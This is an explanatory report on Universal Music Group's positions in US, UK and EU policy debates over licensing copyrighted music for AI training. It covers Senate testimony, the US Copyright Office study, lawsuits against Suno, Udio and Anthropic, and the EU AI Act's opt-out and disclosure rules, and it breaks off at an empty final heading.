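# Universal Music Group's positions in the US, UK and EU consultations on AI and copyright

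## The legal question, and what Universal told the US Senate in 2023

Universal Music Group (UMG) is the world's largest record company and one of the two largest music publishers. Since 2023 it has pressed governments to require AI developers to obtain a licence before they train a model on copyrighted music. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a large body of works. Developers have to copy those works, and copyright is primarily a right to control copying. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each consulted on whether developers need the owner's permission to make these copies.

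Universal Music Group (2026) reported revenue of €12.5 billion for 2025, of which €9.5 billion came from recorded music and €2.3 billion from publishing. Its labels include Motown, Def Jam, Island, Blue Note and Capitol. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, ranks it first among record companies worldwide. UMG had 23% of the global publishing market in 2024, close to Sony's 24% and ahead of Warner's 12%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Luminate's *BMG+Concord Deal Would Underscore the Power of Music Publishing*.

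Universal needs both a publishing business and a recording business because a song on a record carries two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and words) and usually belongs to the songwriter or a publisher. The other covers a particular recorded performance of that composition and usually belongs to a label. Because the owners are often different, a musician who wants to sample an old record generally asks both, and either may refuse.

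### One recording under three sets of rules

Developers gather much of their training data from open datasets and by scraping the internet, and the law firm Slaughter and May notes that this data typically includes protected works. Few people dispute that developers copy those works. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who thinks training is usually lawful, told senators in 2023 that developers copy works when they assemble and prepare the training data, and that this is the step they have to justify. His testimony is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024).

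Suppose a developer building a music generator downloads a pop single from a website. A label owns the recording and a publisher owns the song, so one download copies two protected works.

If the law always requires a licence (an opt-in system), the owners don't have to act first. The developer must get permission from both the label and the publisher before downloading anything, and each can set a price or refuse. A developer who downloads without these licences infringes both copyrights, even if neither owner posted an objection.

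A copyright exception with an opt-out lets developers copy protected material for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text, sound or images to find patterns, unless the owner has objected in the required form. The label and the publisher therefore have to object before a developer copies a single. If they don't, the developer may download it and train on it without paying. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has an exception of this kind for commercial developers, and the objection has to be machine-readable so that software collecting the files can detect it. A label can easily put such a signal on its own website, but it has much less control over a copy that a fan has uploaded somewhere else.

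US law has no special rule for AI training. The developer copies a work and, if the owner sues, pleads fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. The court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. The developer needed no licence if the defence succeeds, but has infringed copyright, perhaps many thousands of times, if it fails. Neither side can be sure of the outcome beforehand. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee counted more than 50 lawsuits on this question, and an expert witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that US courts had decided only a few of them.

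### In whose name a company speaks

A company can respond to a government consultation itself, through a trade association that lobbies for its members, or both. Senator Thom Tillis asked UMG's general counsel, Jeffrey Harleston, about the US patent and copyright offices' outreach on AI. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Jeffrey Harleston*, Harleston replied that trade associations had represented the music community in both offices' efforts, and that UMG had also taken part directly in a Copyright Office roundtable in May 2023.

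UMG's own statements are better evidence of its position than filings by its trade bodies. A trade body has to find wording that all its members can accept, and the RIAA, the US record companies' association, represents UMG's rivals as well as UMG. One member may want a tougher law than the association asks for, while another may be negotiating a licence with the same developers the association is attacking. A trade body's filing shows what the association asked for, but it is at most a hint of what any single member wanted, unless that member adopts the words as its own. UMG spoke for itself in Washington, but no submission in its own name has come to light in the UK or the EU, so the distinction matters most there.

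### The testimony of 12 July 2023

That spring, a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, both UMG artists, went viral. In July, the Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property heard five witnesses on AI and copyright. Jeffrey Harleston, who had been at UMG for thirty years, testified alongside Sag, the illustrator Karla Ortiz, Dana Rao of the software company Adobe, and Ben Brooks of Stability AI, developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

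Harleston (2023), in *Written Testimony of Jeff Harleston*, did not oppose the technology. UMG's artists already used AI in the studio, and the South Korean singer Lee Hyun, whose music UMG distributes, had used a model of his own voice to release a single in six languages on the same day. For Harleston, the difference between that record and the fake Drake was consent. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether a developer should need the originator's consent before training on any artist's work, he answered yes. He also rejected the idea that payment is always enough, since some artists do not want certain uses at any price, and gave the example of the Beatles, who stayed off streaming services for years.

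Hirono doubted that anyone could clear rights on the scale of AI training. Harleston replied that licensed streaming services take in millions of songs every week, with data identifying both the recording and the composition. That is a fair answer for commercially released music, because a handful of companies hold much of the catalogue and the industry already shares standard identifiers. It applies less well to other material. Brooks described a training set of two billion images, and language models that learn from snippets of text from across the internet, most of which nobody has ever catalogued for sale. Adobe had nonetheless trained its image generator, Firefly, on its own licensed stock library, though Rao said his engineers had to do extra work to reach the quality they wanted.

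Harleston's first request to Congress was a federal right of publicity, a right over one's name, image, likeness and voice. Only about half the states had such laws, and they differed. He wanted the federal right to count as intellectual property, override the state laws, and let victims themselves sue, even over non-commercial fakes. In his view, cloning a singer's voice from records often infringes copyright already, because the cloner has to extract the vocal from a recording and copy it for training. But copyright in a recording does not cover the voice itself. A right of publicity would give social media platforms what he called "a hook beyond copyright" for taking deepfakes down.

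This request met the least resistance. Rao proposed a similar right against impersonation, and Brooks accepted that the law should have clear rules on the improper use of a likeness. Sag wanted the right to cover ordinary people as well as stars. He opposed statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, because they attract opportunistic lawyers.

Harleston also asked for labels on AI-generated content. His testimony covered only "fully" AI-generated material, but his later written answers added works "substantially" generated by AI. The broader version is harder to apply. Rao expected that most images would soon be part human and part machine, and Sag foresaw awkward cases, such as a writer who uses a chatbot to smooth a paragraph. Harleston thought labels were insufficient because labeling a song doesn't help the owner if the developer trained on stolen recordings.

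His opposition to new copyright exceptions came by a different route. It is one of seven principles of the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that then had more than 140 trade bodies and other organisations behind it, and Harleston told the senators that UMG concurred with all seven:

1. Technology has long helped human expression, and AI will be no different.
2. Works made by humans will remain essential.
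3. Anyone who uses copyrighted works, or performers' voices and likenesses, needs authorisation and a freely negotiated licence from all the rights holders.
4. Governments should not create new exemptions that let AI developers use creations without permission or payment.
5. Copyright should protect only human creativity.
6. AI needs trustworthiness and transparency to succeed.
7. Creators must have a voice in policymaking.

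The campaign worded the fourth principle, but UMG endorsed it. Harleston did not include it among the four changes to the law that he listed in his written answers. Three of those were the right of publicity, access to training records and labelling. The last was to "future-proof" copyright law, a term he did not define.

Perhaps he saw no need to ask for more because he treated the main question as settled. In his testimony, he called training without authorisation "blatant infringement". Sag told the same senators that training is usually fair use because a properly built model learns facts and patterns from works without reproducing their original expression. But he said a developer could lose that defence if its model produced recognisable copies. No US court had yet settled the point, and UMG argued it in detail only later, before the Copyright Office.

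### The Catch-22

Harleston put the most weight on access to training records, and his written answers gave the problem a name. The argument runs as follows.

1. To enforce a copyright, an owner must prove that someone violated it, which here means proving that the developer copied a registered work.
2. Most developers keep their training data closed, so the owner cannot look.
3. A court can force the developer to open its files, in the stage of a lawsuit known as discovery.
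4. Discovery comes only after the owner has sued.
5. The owner therefore needs the evidence in order to sue, and has to sue in order to get the evidence.

He wanted Congress to require developers to keep detailed records of what they train on, including any licences, and to let copyright owners inspect those records without going to court.

Taken literally, the argument claims too much. A plaintiff in a US federal court must allege plausible facts at the outset but can prove them later. Some owners also had other ways to find out whether their work had been used. Brooks told the hearing that anyone could search the open dataset behind Stable Diffusion by name or web address, and Ortiz had discovered that almost all her work was in training data. Harleston himself testified that UMG knew some AI systems had trained on its recordings, lyrics and cover art. This problem didn't keep UMG out of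 court for long, either. It later sued the AI music company Udio, and Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup* records a private settlement in late October 2025 that included compensation.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Being able to sue is of little use to someone who cannot pay for years of litigation, and Harleston testified that the need to sue was an insurmountable roadblock for individual creators in particular. Even a large company can lack evidence. Dobson (2025) reports in *AI and copyright law* that the picture agency Getty Images withdrew its main infringement claims against Stability AI in the English High Court that June because of evidential problems. One was that Getty could not show that the training had happened in Britain, and a list of the training images would not have fixed that. So the case for access is strongest for a lone songwriter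 facing a closed dataset, and much weaker for UMG.

Access also affects opt-outs. Brooks cited the opt-out requests Stability AI had received by then, covering more than 160 million images, as a sign of good faith. Harleston replied that it is hard to opt out when you do not know what has been opted in.

### Whether developers may keep anything back

Tillis asked when, if ever, a developer should be allowed to keep its training records from the public. Harleston answered that no circumstance could justify it. He dismissed the objection that training data is a trade secret, saying the risk of bias, misinformation and harm to copyright owners was too great.

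Tillis put the same question to Stability AI. Brooks (2023), in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, replied that open datasets help outsiders check a model for bias but may not be feasible in every case. A dataset's content and structure affect how well the model performs, so a developer may have commercial reasons to keep the dataset closed. Companies also adapt general models with their own private data, and Brooks gave the example of a bank that needs to do so without exposing sensitive customer data.

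The bank example is enough to refute "no circumstance", but not the rest of Harleston's case, because he was asking for two things. One was publication to everybody, which does threaten trade secrets and sometimes privacy. The other was inspection by copyright owners, which would resolve the Catch-22 by itself and which a law could require them to keep confidential. The trade-secret objection is much weaker against inspection. Stability AI's own practice weakens it further, since the company had named the public dataset behind its best-known model and continued to compete. In his testimony, Harleston had asked only for a way for rightsholders to inspect the records, which is easier to defend than his answer to Tillis.

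### Foreign laws to copy and to avoid

Tillis also asked which foreign policies the United States should consider or avoid. Harleston praised the EU's draft AI Act for its proposals on pre-release review of generative models, record-keeping, transparency and labelling. He warned against the TDM exceptions in Japan (2009 and 2018) and Singapore (2021). He added that the UK had rejected such a policy because of the harm it would do to its creative industries. He was referring to an exception that the British government had proposed in 2022 and then dropped.

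Brooks drew the opposite lesson from the same countries, citing Japan, Singapore and the EU as places that had created safe harbours for AI training, with effects similar to fair use. Sag told the hearing that overly restrictive American rules would push developers to move key work abroad, and he saw some merit in the EU's opt-out for commercial text and data mining. Harleston's written answer praised the EU's draft transparency rules but did not mention the EU's existing mining exception.

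## The US Copyright Office study, 2023 to 2026

Seven weeks after the Senate hearing, the US Copyright Office began a study of AI. The Office registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law, but it cannot change the law or decide lawsuits. Its notice of inquiry of 30 August 2023 invited comments on the use of copyrighted works in training, how much developers should disclose, and the legal status of AI output (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). The Office received more than 10,000 comments.

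### Universal's 99 pages

UMG's answers to the Copyright Office's questions became public on 1 November 2023, and the trade publication Music Business Worldwide (2023) quoted them at length. The month before, UMG's publishing arm had sued Anthropic, developer of the chatbot Claude, over song lyrics. Anthropic also filed answers to the Office's questions.

UMG wrote that copying its whole catalogue to build commercial products was "anything but fair use". It argued that this copying had none of the usual justifications, such as parody or news reporting, and competed directly with the copied works. UMG already licensed music for technical purposes, including AI tools that recommend songs, and said this income helped pay for new artists.

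Anthropic cited cases in which courts had allowed copying for search tools and statistical analysis. It also argued that the legal test is whether a new work substitutes for the original, and that more competition in the market is not enough. These arguments appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the study's report on training. If a model trained on thousands of country records generates a passable ballad that resembles none of them in particular, the ballad does no harm that copyright recognises on Anthropic's view, whereas on UMG's view it takes listeners from the records used to train the model.

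UMG was "adamantly opposed" to an opt-out. Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right to copy their works and to authorise others to do so, and UMG argued that an owner's silence does not authorise copying. This argument holds only if the developer needs authorisation, and a developer whose copying is fair use does not. UMG's practical objection is better, because an opt-out signal on the owner's website does not cover copies posted elsewhere.

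UMG said it already had licensing agreements with hundreds of digital music businesses and was ready to make deals with AI companies. It saw no legal or technical barrier to licensing, and thought large developers could easily afford the cost. Anthropic replied that a universal licensing requirement would make most works unavailable, because nobody actively manages or licenses them. Both claims can be true, since owners of hit records are much easier to find than owners of most text online.

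UMG also argued that AI output is never copyrightable. A prompt such as "poem about pine trees" supplies only an idea, and the system chooses the expression. A long and original prompt might itself be copyrightable, but the resulting song would not be.

Finally, UMG asked for a federal right of publicity and a ban on voice-clone models made without the singer's consent. It wanted courts to weigh free speech case by case, because broad exemptions in some state laws let defendants escape liability by labelling a clone as satire, for example. In July, Harleston had asked the Senate for a federal right that would override state laws, but in its comments UMG asked for a federal minimum that would leave those laws in force. This would protect artists in states with stronger laws, but it would also preserve some of the patchwork of state laws that Harleston had complained about.

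### The April 2024 meeting

By the following spring, UMG feared that the Office would report too late. Five of its executives held a half-hour video call with the Office on 22 April 2024, and UMG summarised the call in a letter three days later (Universal Music Group, 2024). Chris Horton, who ran strategic technology, demonstrated two new song generators, Udio and Suno. UMG had no access to their training records, but it thought the source of the training data was obvious because the output sounded so much like well-known artists.

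UMG wanted the Office to declare that training on copyrighted works infringes, without waiting for its report. It also wanted the Office to recommend amending Section 106 to make it "abundantly clear" that owners have the exclusive right to license their works for AI training. UMG argued that lawsuits were moving too slowly and that developers could not practically remove a song from a model once they had trained on it. It added that companies that might otherwise pay for licences were unwilling to do so while their competitors trained for free. UMG mentioned in passing that music publishers had set up a portal for opting out under EU law.

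In the same meeting, UMG maintained that current law was already clear. It explained that it had asked for a restatement of the law because people were ignoring it, which is consistent with that position. But the developers did not accept that they were breaking the law, and the courts had not yet settled whether their defence worked.

The amendment would also not have settled whether fair use covers training. Section 106 already covers copying, and the rights it lists are subject to fair use. A developer sued under the clarified version could still plead fair use unless Congress also excluded training from it. UMG's summary of the meeting does not include a request for that exclusion.

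### Universal's reply to Suno and Udio

In June 2024, UMG and other record companies sued Suno and Udio. Harleston (2024) wrote to the Office on 3 December because he did not expect the courts to rule before it finished its study. He attacked four arguments that the two companies had made in their court filings and on their websites.

Udio's main legal argument was about copies that the public never hears. A developer copies recordings, trains a model on them and releases only new songs. Udio told the court that judges had approved this "intermediate" copying every time the question came up, so long as the final product did not infringe. Harleston answered that four of its five cases did not discuss any such doctrine and turned on other facts:

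- Google copied books to make them searchable, and showed readers only snippets.
- An image search engine displayed thumbnails too small and unclear to replace the photographs.
- A plagiarism checker copied works without hurting any market for them.
- Google reused some of Oracle's programming code, which is functional and gets less protection than art.

He is right that none of these products replaced the originals. The judges did not use the word "intermediate", but that matters less because several of them approved wholesale copying that the public did not see.

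Udio's remaining case, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), is harder for UMG. Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console. Harleston stressed that Sega's customers got more games as a result. But Accolade's games also competed with Sega's own, and the court held that entering the market for works of the same type did not in itself count against the copier. Meta quoted that passage to the Office, and Harleston did not address it in his letter. He could have replied that Accolade wrote a few games of its own, whereas a song generator can produce millions of tracks from what it learned. He came close to this when he wrote that no court had ever excused someone who copied an owner's entire catalogue and then flooded the market with substitutes. That was true, but courts had hardly had a chance to rule on such conduct.

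The second argument was that a model learns as people do. Udio compared its model to students who listen to music and study scores, and Suno compared its own to a kid who listens to rock and then writes rock songs. Harleston replied that no musician stores exact copies of millions of recordings. Musicians also usually pay for the music they hear or watch adverts to hear it on YouTube. He said that the infringement lay in making unauthorised copies, not in learning.

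The point about payment is stronger because it doesn't depend on how a model works. Harleston's own account of training weakens the other point, because he describes a process that finds statistical patterns among musical features, which is close to what Udio said its model did. A court has to decide under fair use whether the copies need authorisation.

Suno also called its product "a new kind of musical instrument" that helps people make original music. Harleston compared the user to someone who asks a friend to write a love song and then claims to be its co-author. His comparison is stronger because Udio acknowledged in its user guide that one prompt describes an infinite number of possible tracks, which undermines the claim that the user composed the result. The argument is less convincing for a user who writes the lyrics and generates only the music. Harleston also asserted, without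 evidence, that these models can never create a new genre.

The last argument was that the labels wanted to own musical styles. Harleston called this a red herring. UMG had already told the Office that copyright does not protect style, and the lawsuits were about recordings copied in training. Yet most of the damage he described came from output, and much of that output imitates a style without copying a song. UMG was claiming that a flood of machine-made jazz should count against the company that copied jazz records to produce it. That is different from claiming to own jazz, but Udio had reason to see some similarity. Harleston relied on A2IM and RIAA's *Comments of the American Association of Independent Music* (2023), a joint filing by two trade bodies, for evidence that output sometimes contains actual recorded sounds.

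Elsewhere in the letter, he cited Soundraw, Rightsify and Loudly, which train on music they own or have permission to use, as proof that developers don't need to infringe. He also wrote that nobody could convincingly simulate popular music without UMG's catalogue. If that is true, these smaller companies' success doesn't show that a developer could build a competitive pop generator without a deal with UMG, which can set the price or refuse.

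### What the Office decided

The Office reported in three parts. The first, in 2024, recommended a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas (AI imitations of a real person's voice or likeness). As UMG had asked, the right would leave state laws in place, and courts would weigh it against free speech case by case. UMG had also wanted the right to be assignable, but the Office would not let people sign it away permanently. The Office proposed liability for distributing a replica, not for creating one, which would not amount to a ban on voice-clone models.

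The second part, on copyrightability, came out on 29 January 2025. The Office reaffirmed that copyright requires a human author, as BananaIP's *Generative AI Training and Copyright* notes, and agreed with UMG that prompts alone are not enough with current technology. It did not go as far as UMG's "never", because a person can still own any of their own expression that survives in the output, or creative changes they make afterwards.

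The Office published its training report on 9 May 2025, and the findings on market harm were the most favorable to UMG. The Office accepted that AI output can harm a market by diluting it, even when no new work resembles an existing one. It gave the example of thousands of AI romance novels, which would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training. For music, it quoted UMG's warning that "cheap content oversupply" shrinks each artist's share of streaming royalties. The Office acknowledged that market dilution was "uncharted territory". Critics had told it that counting competition from a whole class of works could in effect ban the technology.

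The Copyright Office did not adopt UMG's view that training is simply infringement. It thought that many training uses were likely to be transformative, meaning that they serve a new purpose, which favours fair use. Training for research or analysis had the best chance of being fair use. But it said that using vast numbers of works commercially to make competing content, especially after obtaining them illegally, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", and UMG describes Suno's conduct in very similar terms.

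The Office agreed that major record companies could license their catalogues for training, and named popular music as a promising field for licensing. It was less sure about material with scattered or unknown owners. It said that unlicensed training should count against the developer where licences are available, but that fair use becomes more likely where they are impossible to get, because there is then no market to harm. Some commenters considered this circular, since a market for licences exists only if the law requires them. Courts deal with this by counting only markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and UMG's existing deals help it meet that test.

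The Office agreed with UMG that an opt-out is inconsistent with the principle of consent. It added that, if Congress created an exception for training, an opt-out would at least leave owners some control. It did not recommend amending Section 106. It concluded that existing law was adequate and that the licensing market should develop without government intervention. It said Congress could consider extended collective licensing, in which an organisation licenses a whole sector's works and individual owners may withdraw, if that market failed for particular kinds of work.

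The study does not bind courts. In *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, the law firm Manatt expected the training report to have some persuasive authority but thought it unclear how much. The Office had released only a "pre-publication" version, less than 24 hours before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed, and promised a final version without substantive changes. The final version had not appeared by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law (2025), and press coverage in late October 2026 still cited the May 2025 text.

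### What the courts have held since

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025, in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write produces more competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought the comparison didn't fit, because teaching schoolchildren doesn't enable one person to generate countless competing works. He still ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both decisions depended on the facts before the judge. UMG may be better placed than those plaintiffs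 to show market harm, because Suno sells only music and its tracks can draw on the same streaming royalties.

An appeals court has since ruled for a copyright owner, Thomson Reuters. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' competing research service. In February 2025, a judge held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, ABA Journal reported. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argued for the owners' side that the reasoning reaches well beyond Ross.

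The Ross case helps UMG on direct competition. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Ross had conceded to the appeals court that, "at some level", its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user. But Suno can argue that its use is more transformative than Ross's, because a song generator produces something new, while Ross's tool found passages in existing court opinions.

UMG's own cases remained undecided in early November 2026. In the first Suno case, which concerns 560 recordings, the parties' main motions for judgment are due on 22 June 2027. UMG and Sony filed a second suit against Suno in September 2026 over more than 60,000 other recordings. The same judge has both cases, and Suno asked him to pause the second until he rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

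In its October answer, Suno admitted that it had built its models from millions of recordings and had used a downloading tool to take training audio from YouTube (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). UMG therefore no longer needs to infer from the sound of the output that Suno copied commercial music. The dispute is now about fair use, market dilution and whether Suno unlawfully bypassed YouTube's technical protection.

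The case against Anthropic is further along. In March 2026, Universal and two other publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, in training and in Claude's output. Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that Lee seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use at an October hearing. She called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" at a later hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges often test both sides at hearings, so neither remark reliably predicts her decision.

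### Licences, and whose consent they need

UMG has meanwhile tested its claim about licensing by making deals with AI companies, which show that licensing is possible for a developer that makes only music. In October 2025 it settled with Udio and agreed to license recordings and songs for a new Udio service. Udio had argued in court in 2024 that its copying was fair use. In November 2025 Klay, another AI music company, announced licences from all three major record companies.

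The deals are weaker evidence about developers in general. Udio agreed while UMG was suing it, and the terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a small company could afford them. One licence also covers only one owner's share of the music. In June 2026 Sony was still suing Udio, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Klay's agreements are also weak evidence about chatbots, because chatbot developers want text from millions of unconnected people as well as lyrics from a few publishers.

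A licence from the copyright owner is also different from the artist's consent. In a memo to staff in October 2025, UMG's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, promised not to license any model that uses an artist's voice, or generates songs incorporating the artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent. That promise would not require UMG to ask a singer before licensing her records to train a model that produces songs with neither her voice nor her melodies, although her contract might.

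Harleston had told the Senate that a developer should need the originator's consent before training on any artist's work. Copyright law does not require the artist's consent when a label owns the recording, because the label holds the right to license it. Book publishing has the same problem. The academic publisher Wiley expected to earn $44 million from AI deals and confirmed in 2024 that its authors could not opt out.

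Artists and copyright owners can also disagree over money. Tech Times reported that the American Federation of Musicians sued UMG and Warner in June 2026 over the proceeds of their AI settlements.

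## The EU AI Act's copyright rules, 2023 to 2026

UMG opposes opt-outs in principle, but in the European Union it has to use one. The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive covers only works that the developer can lawfully access and the owner has not expressly reserved. The AI Act of 2024 kept this exception and gave developers new duties.

### How the two laws fit together

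Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting reservations under Article 4. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. A provider needs a licence to mine a song once the owner has properly reserved it, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). If the owner has not reserved it, Article 53 does not require the provider to ask permission or pay.

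These duties began in August 2025 and cover any model offered in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. These details come from Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act’s rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026).

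Article 53 plainly covers a large chatbot that can recite lyrics. A generator that makes only music may not count as a general-purpose model. In that case, its developer would not have to publish a summary of its training content, although copyright law would still apply to the developer's copying.

### How Universal opts out

Universal Music Group's *Reservation of Rights* is a short, undated web page. It is written on behalf of UMG, its publishing arm and every subsidiary UMG owns or controls, and it leaves any other reservation by UMG in force.

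The first clause prohibits any access, copying or other use of UMG's content without a written licence. It covers recordings, videos, artwork, photographs, metadata, compositions and lyrics, including those UMG acquires later, and gives AI training as one example of a prohibited use. Its literal wording goes well beyond copyright, which does not stop anyone from noting a song's release date. How far it applies therefore depends on its qualification, "to the fullest extent permitted under any applicable law".

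The second clause is the one relevant to the EU exception. It reserves, in every country, all rights that UMG has not specifically licensed, and it names both text and data mining and Article 4.

UMG then declares that unauthorised use unreasonably prejudices its legitimate interests and conflicts with the normal exploitation of its content. This wording follows the "three-step test", a rule in international treaties that limits copyright exceptions. The declaration gives UMG a second argument if a court finds the opt-out defective, but UMG would still have to prove the harm.

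The page ends with the statement that UMG's content "may be identified through publicly available means". It doesn't list songs or refer to a database, so a developer has to work out which files belong to UMG. This is feasible for a properly labelled single but much harder for an untitled clip on a fan's website.

UMG's publishing arm also uses RightsAndAI.com, the rights reservation portal that UMG mentioned to the US Copyright Office in April 2024. The International Confederation of Music Publishers (ICMP), the publishers' global trade body, had launched it that month. Complete Music Update's *ICMP launches rights reservations portal* (2024) reported that all three major publishers had registered. In Music Business Worldwide's *Major music companies fight back against unlicensed AI in new ICMP-led initiative*, Jackie Alway, a UMG executive who chaired ICMP, called the portal "an additional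 resource" for protecting songwriters.

The portal's declaration states that developers need permission and that exceptions generally do not apply, but it reserves the publishers' rights in case one does. UMG can therefore opt out without conceding that it should have to. The declaration also reserves rights against US fair use, probably to no effect, because that defence does not depend on permission.

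The portal provides a file listing the participating publishers for use by crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. A crawler that finds a page of lyrics would still need to identify the song's publisher.

### Whether a web page is machine-readable

The directive requires owners to reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online. Lawyers disagree about whether a statement in ordinary English qualifies, now that software can interpret such statements.

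The leading case concerns LAION, a German non-profit that built a dataset of 5.85 billion images paired with text. LAION downloaded one of Robert Kneschke's photos from a stock agency whose website prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. In 2024 a Hamburg court leaned towards accepting the agency's wording, reasoning that modern AI can understand it. The court did not decide the point, according to *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*.

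Hamburg's appeal court took the opposite view on 10 December 2025, holding that the agency's natural-language opt-out did not have the required form, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025). The ruling is bad for UMG, whose page is also written in prose. But the court was judging the technology of 2021, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* expresses doubt that it would reach the same result on facts from 2025. Unlike UMG's page, the agency's terms also did not mention text and data mining, so a machine would have had to interpret them. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

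A more technical signal would remove the doubt about the opt-out's form, but it would not solve the problem of copies on other sites. The most common such signal is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers should not visit. STM's *Rights Reservation*, guidance from a trade body for academic publishers, warns that the instruction is lost when someone copies the content to another site. The EU's intellectual property office found in May 2025 that no opt-out method had become the single standard, according to MLex's *Study on generative AI from a copyright perspective issued by EUIPO* (2025).

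Two Munich rulings could let copyright owners avoid the question. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics and Suno over six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". In the OpenAI case, the court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that this copy does not serve text and data mining (Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). It applied similar reasoning to Suno on 31 July 2026, because relatively simple prompts made the model reproduce the songs (Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, 2026).

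The Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) records that GEMA had put its reservation in the legal notice on its website. But if memorised copies fall outside the exception, their owner does not need a valid opt-out. This would help UMG most with its biggest hits, which models are more likely to memorise. The opt-out still matters for an obscure track that no prompt can reproduce. Neither ruling is final, because Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes the appeal in the OpenAI case, and Suno was considering one in August.

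The EU's Court of Justice could settle whether Article 4 covers AI training at all. The Commission expected it to interpret the exception in *Like Company*, a Hungarian press publisher's case against Google over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges, urged them not to answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). Harleston had described much the same difficulty to the US Senate as a Catch-22. The judges need not follow Szpunar, and two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending.

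### What developers promise and what they disclose

The Commission published two documents in July 2025 to put Article 53 into practice. The first is a code of practice that providers may sign to show they comply. Signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and to respect other machine-readable signals that standards bodies adopt or that an EU-led process identifies. They also promise to reduce the risk that products built on their models will generate infringing output. Providers that do not sign must still comply with Article 53.

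Under the third draft, from March 2025, developers who got data from others would have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the original collectors had obeyed robots.txt. The final code has no such commitment. That is a significant loss for record companies, because a developer can receive a recording in someone else's dataset without crawling the site whose owner objected.

The second document is a template for the public summary of training content. Providers must describe their public and private datasets, name the large public ones, and give their crawlers' names and collection dates. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

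What this would reveal about one particular recording depends on where the developer found it:

| Source of the recording | What the summary shows | Whether the owner can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A large public dataset | The dataset's name | Yes, if outsiders can search the dataset |
| A heavily scraped website | The site's domain | Only that the developer scraped the site |
| A small fan site outside the top 10% | A general description of the scraped content | No |
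| A private dataset | A general description of the dataset | No |

For most recordings, the summary can suggest that a developer used the work but cannot prove it. If a developer lists a video site with billions of clips, UMG can reasonably suspect that some of its music was among them, but it cannot tell which songs. The Commission also recommends that providers answer owners who ask about their works on specific domains, but providers may decline. Harleston had asked for a right to inspect the records.

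The European Commission defends the template as a balance between owners' need for information and developers' trade secrets. The Act partly supports this position, since it requires a summary rather than an inventory of every recording. But the Act also says the summary should help owners exercise and enforce their rights, which is hard for owners who cannot tell whether a developer used their work.

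### The coalition's complaint and the industry's reply

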